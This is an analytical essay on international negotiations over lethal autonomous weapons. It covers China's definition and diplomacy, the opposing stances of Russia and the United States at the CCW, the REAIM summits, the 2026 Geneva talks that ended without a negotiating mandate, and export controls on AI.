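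That comparison partly supports both sides. In April 2018 China's delegation asked for a protocol that China's own paper had dropped within the previous week. This looks more like poor coordination than careful planning, since a government can be vague without contradicting itself. But the five features of China's definition hardly changed between 2018 and 2025, although domestic priorities did. Concern about risk grew from 2019, and the success of ChatGPT after late 2022 strengthened the case for faster development. China's leaders may have wanted to keep the definition, or it may have survived because a text agreed by several agencies is hard to reopen.

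China's policymaking on weapons may be less divided than its civilian policymaking. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that neither Xi Jinping nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the details of AI policy, but their evidence is mostly about online content, industry and research, whereas the military is the armed wing of the Party. Even in science policy, a leading group within the State Council brings together representatives of the Party, the military and the ministries, so China has ways to coordinate its position when it wants to.

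Both explanations could be true at different times. Officials with different aims may have agreed in 2018 on a definition they could all accept, and China's leaders may then have kept it because it let them support a ban while building weapons. Qiao-Franco and Bode's account is compatible with this, since they also think the narrow definition serves a purpose. Their argument explains where the definition came from more convincingly than why China has kept it for so long.

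## Can rules be agreed when China, Russia and the United States want different things?

Even if China's leaders settled on one view of autonomous weapons, Russia or the United States could still block a treaty under the CCW's consensus rule. In 2023, Bode and colleagues compared the three countries, all leading developers of these weapons, and found that they disagreed widely in Geneva. China would accept a ban on a few extreme weapons, Russia wants no new rules, and the United States prefers a flexible standard of its own.

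### What the three powers want

Russia argues that existing IHL is "sufficient" for every kind of weapon. Its delegates have called the debate on regulation "speculative" and "premature" because they regard AWS as future technology, and they want the debate to exclude systems already in service. Yet they cite experience with those same systems when they praise autonomy for its precision. Russia says it is committed to human control, but would leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. It considers the CCW "an optimal forum", and the consensus rule there lets it block any proposal. In 2022 its delegation held up the GGE's work with procedural demands.

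Russia's conduct in Ukraine has damaged the argument that existing law is enough, since that can only be true if states obey the law. In July 2022 Russian officials said that "high-precision" missiles had hit a meeting of Ukrainian military officials in Vinnytsia. The missiles had struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians.

American policy is based on a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban the development or use of AWS. In 2018 the United States told the GGE that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. American delegates also argue that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, and that states should encourage such innovation rather than stigmatise it. This is a serious argument,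 since human soldiers also make terrible mistakes. But the word "appropriate" lets the state that owns the weapon decide how much human judgement is enough. The American delegation has offered the Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of human–machine interaction, although AutoNorms found that operators of such systems often have little real control.

All three countries are building weapons with more autonomy and see military AI as part of a contest between great powers. Each also describes the problem in a way that excludes its own weapons. Bode and colleagues conclude that none of the three supports meaningful international regulation.

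### Negotiating without them

Bode and colleagues therefore propose that willing states negotiate outside the CCW, in one of two ways. The first is through the UN General Assembly, which can open treaty negotiations by a two-thirds majority, as it did for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The second is through a separate conference that governments set up themselves. Canada led such a process on landmines, and Norway and Ireland led one on cluster munitions. Bode and colleagues think that states from the Global South, the poorer countries mostly outside Europe and North America, could lead this time, as many of them did on nuclear weapons.

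For the treaty's content, they point to the Red Cross's recommendations. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and regulate the rest by limiting what they may attack, for how long and over how large an area.

Bode and colleagues accept that the main developers would probably stay out of such a treaty. They argue that a treaty can still stigmatise a weapon and make having it more politically damaging, even for states that never sign, and they see the landmine and cluster munition treaties as examples.

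Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatize than landmines. Anyone who finds a landmine can see what it is, but a government accused of using an autonomous weapon could always say that an operator had approved the strike. There is also a difficulty if, as AutoNorms argues, norms grow out of designing and using weapons. A treaty among states that do little of either would then leave the main source of the norm unchanged. Bode and colleagues partly concede this when they write that new principles will succeed only if they engage with norms already set in practice.

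### Votes at the UN and summits elsewhere

General Assembly votes show that rules on LAWS may have enough support for a two-thirds majority. China abstained on a resolution about the dangers of LAWS in November 2023, and again in 2025, when 156 states voted in favour. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Two-thirds of the UN's 193 members is 129, and abstentions like China's do not count when a two-thirds majority is calculated.

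But voting for a resolution is easier than voting for a treaty process that Russia and the United States reject. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that, shortly before the CCW's November conference, the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. That is one more than two-thirds of the UN's membership, and some of those countries might not want to negotiate outside the CCW.

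The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a less encouraging precedent. They bring governments together outside the CCW to agree declarations that have no legal force, so governments give up little by signing. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes how support for the declarations fell. China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and China, Russia, Israel and the United States refused.

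The text in Spain was meant to put the earlier declarations into practice. It drew on an expert commission that wanted humans to be responsible at every stage of a system's life and AI to be barred from authorising nuclear strikes. REAIM covers military AI in general, so a state that refuses to sign there might still vote for an AWS treaty. But if half the participants decline a voluntary text, a binding one will need very determined sponsors. Hiebert wants middle powers to draw up a code of conduct anyway and keep it ready for a time when the military powers see its value.

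### Geneva in 2026

The GGE met in March and again from the end of August, when its three-year mandate was running out. On the last scheduled day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group still adopted its report, including the description of LAWS. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

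The review conference in November had to decide whether those talks would begin. In October an Irish-led coalition of 50 states had asked for a strict mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), the coalition wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and to deliver a draft protocol that year. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

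In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the proposed wording weakened. By his account, Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. The majority then gave up the protocol for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

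At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but also told reporters that the glass was half full or half empty, according to ABC News.

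Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the *Guardian* distinguished between them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). They accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but said the American delegates were looking for a consensus statement. The United States was still unwilling to commit to a binding protocol, and it proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate.

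China was not among the countries accused of obstruction. With Russia objecting, it could be open to a new protocol at little risk to itself. Some European support may have been just as weak. France and Germany belonged to the Irish-led coalition in October, but the *Guardian* reported that at the conference they resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

The conference confirmed what Bode and colleagues had written about the consensus rule three years earlier, but gave less support to their remedy. The seven countries that pressed hardest for a treaty, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, brought their proposal to the CCW, and the majority spent the last night making concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board. Løvold says that states serious about protecting people must now go elsewhere. They may do so, but the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason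 to wait until 2028.

### Ambition and fear in China's diplomacy

If willing states made a treaty elsewhere, China would have to decide whether to join. Its wider diplomacy on AI gives some idea of how it might choose. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think China pursues this diplomacy because it wants international rules that suit its own technological development and because it fears that Western countries will cut it off. They think foreign observers usually recognise the ambition but overlook the fear.

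ChatGPT's success added to the fear caused by the American chip restrictions, because Chinese language models at first performed poorly in comparison. Before 2022, Chinese scholars tended to rank China as level with the United States in AI, but later analyses call it a "world leading follower". Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that American trade restrictions "divide the world" and undermine developing countries' right to development.

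China has responded by becoming more active in international institutions. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which backed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's idea of a new UN body for AI. China did not specify what the body would do, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek infer that it is not ready for new oversight institutions or binding AI treaties. For now, China seems to want a place where governments can discuss risks and share benefits. Its recent approach to LAWS looks similar, in that it generally supports an agreement but is in no hurry to negotiate one.

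The 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity, which China led, was partly defensive. The earlier American resolution had emphasised human rights and fundamental freedoms, while China's called for help for developing countries and an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", which can easily be read as a complaint about export controls. China even initiated joint statements on protecting disabled people, children and women from harm by AI in the UN Human Rights Council, where other governments often criticise it.

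Much of this effort is directed at the Global South. Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies are building data centres and networks in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, partly because growth has slowed at home and Western markets have become harder to enter. Qiao-Franco and van Beek doubt that China will dominate these regions. Many countries there value their independence from any great power and often combine Chinese hardware with American software.

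Governments in the Global South usually want a wider ban on autonomous weapons than China has offered. If they led the proposed treaty negotiations outside the CCW, China would have to choose between its weapons programmes and the partners it has been courting. Fear of isolation might then bring China closer to the treaty than Russia or the United States. But that fear did not make China sign in Seoul, where more than 60 countries did.

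Qiao-Franco and van Beek advise European governments to consider how their measures add to China's sense of threat. They accept that Europe will want to keep its technological advantages, and do not settle which restrictions do more good than harm. They recommend cooperation where it is realistic, for example on technical standards, AI ethics and research with open-source models. They also suggest crisis communication channels for military AI and talks about AI in nuclear command. Governments could start on both without first agreeing on a definition of LAWS.

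### Export controls and distrust

In a 2024 essay in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Qiao-Franco and Mahmoud Javadi, who studies AI governance at Erasmus University Rotterdam, describe a vicious circle. They argue that states worried about military AI restrict access to civilian technology, because much of it also has military uses. The countries affected then become less cooperative in arms control talks, since they expect any new rule to justify further restrictions, and their distrust encourages more controls.

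AI is also unusually hard to control. Software crosses borders with little trace, inspectors cannot easily tell from millions of lines of code what a system can do, and customers abroad can use software through the cloud without possessing it. Export controls may therefore do considerable political damage without preventing militaries from using the technology.

Qiao-Franco and Javadi's main evidence that the circle affects arms control is China's abstention in November 2023, which they find surprising because China had earlier supported a ban. The timing only loosely supports their argument. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, yet China endorsed the REAIM declaration the following year, in a country that was itself joining the controls. The abstention did come three months after a second American order, on investment. But China had only supported a narrow ban, so it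 had reason to be wary of a broader resolution whatever happened to its chip supply. The essay also presents China's military spending as a likely response to Western restrictions. It cites a 63 per cent increase between 2013 and 2022, but most of that increase came before the chip controls.

Qiao-Franco and Javadi recommend Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks among scientists, engineers and business people, as a first step towards a control system open to all states. They consider it essential that the United States and China steer this together. In the 2023 paper, Qiao-Franco and her co-authors instead emphasised that other states should go ahead without waiting for the great powers. The two strategies can run side by side, but under the 2023 strategy a country such as Brazil or Ireland would write the rules now, whereas under the other it would first help the United States and China trust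 each other.

Others have since argued for starting with the United States and China. At a lecture in Beijing in July 2026, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, said a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and wanted the two countries to take it up. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, said they should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe.

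### Who may press the button

In her interview with Radboud University, Qiao-Franco says she is "cautiously positive" and expects states to reach some agreement, though probably only on minimal requirements. She has attended and analysed many of the expert talks, and has concluded that no country wants machines to make life-and-death decisions. She also mentions the understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

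Qiao-Franco says governments differ over who may "press the button". The United States, Japan, Britain and Canada would let AI do so, because they think people can exercise control earlier, when they develop and test the weapon. Other countries insist that only a commander may press it. A state in the first group can therefore say sincerely that it opposes machines deciding who dies, and still field a weapon that picks its own target. Russia has been less willing even to use the language of human control. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

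Qiao-Franco also sees a rough division between the Global North, which generally supports developing these weapons, and the Global South, which usually wants a complete ban. Wars are more common in the South, so its countries could become testing grounds for weapons they do not have. But she warns that overly strict rules may be counterproductive if they prevent states from exploring what AI can do.

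Qiao-Franco thinks that any rule will depend on trust, because no state knows what the others are hiding or how they would behave in a war. This is a stronger objection to a treaty on autonomy than to one on landmines, because outsiders can count landmines. The need for trust also makes the relationship between the United States and China central. She sees no slowdown in their competition, and speaks of "a de facto arms race in advanced military technologies". In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove bureaucratic barriers to using AI, including in what its memo called "kill chain execution". During the week of the November conference, according to the United States, Xi and Donald Trump discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The American delegation in Geneva still would not agree to a binding treaty.
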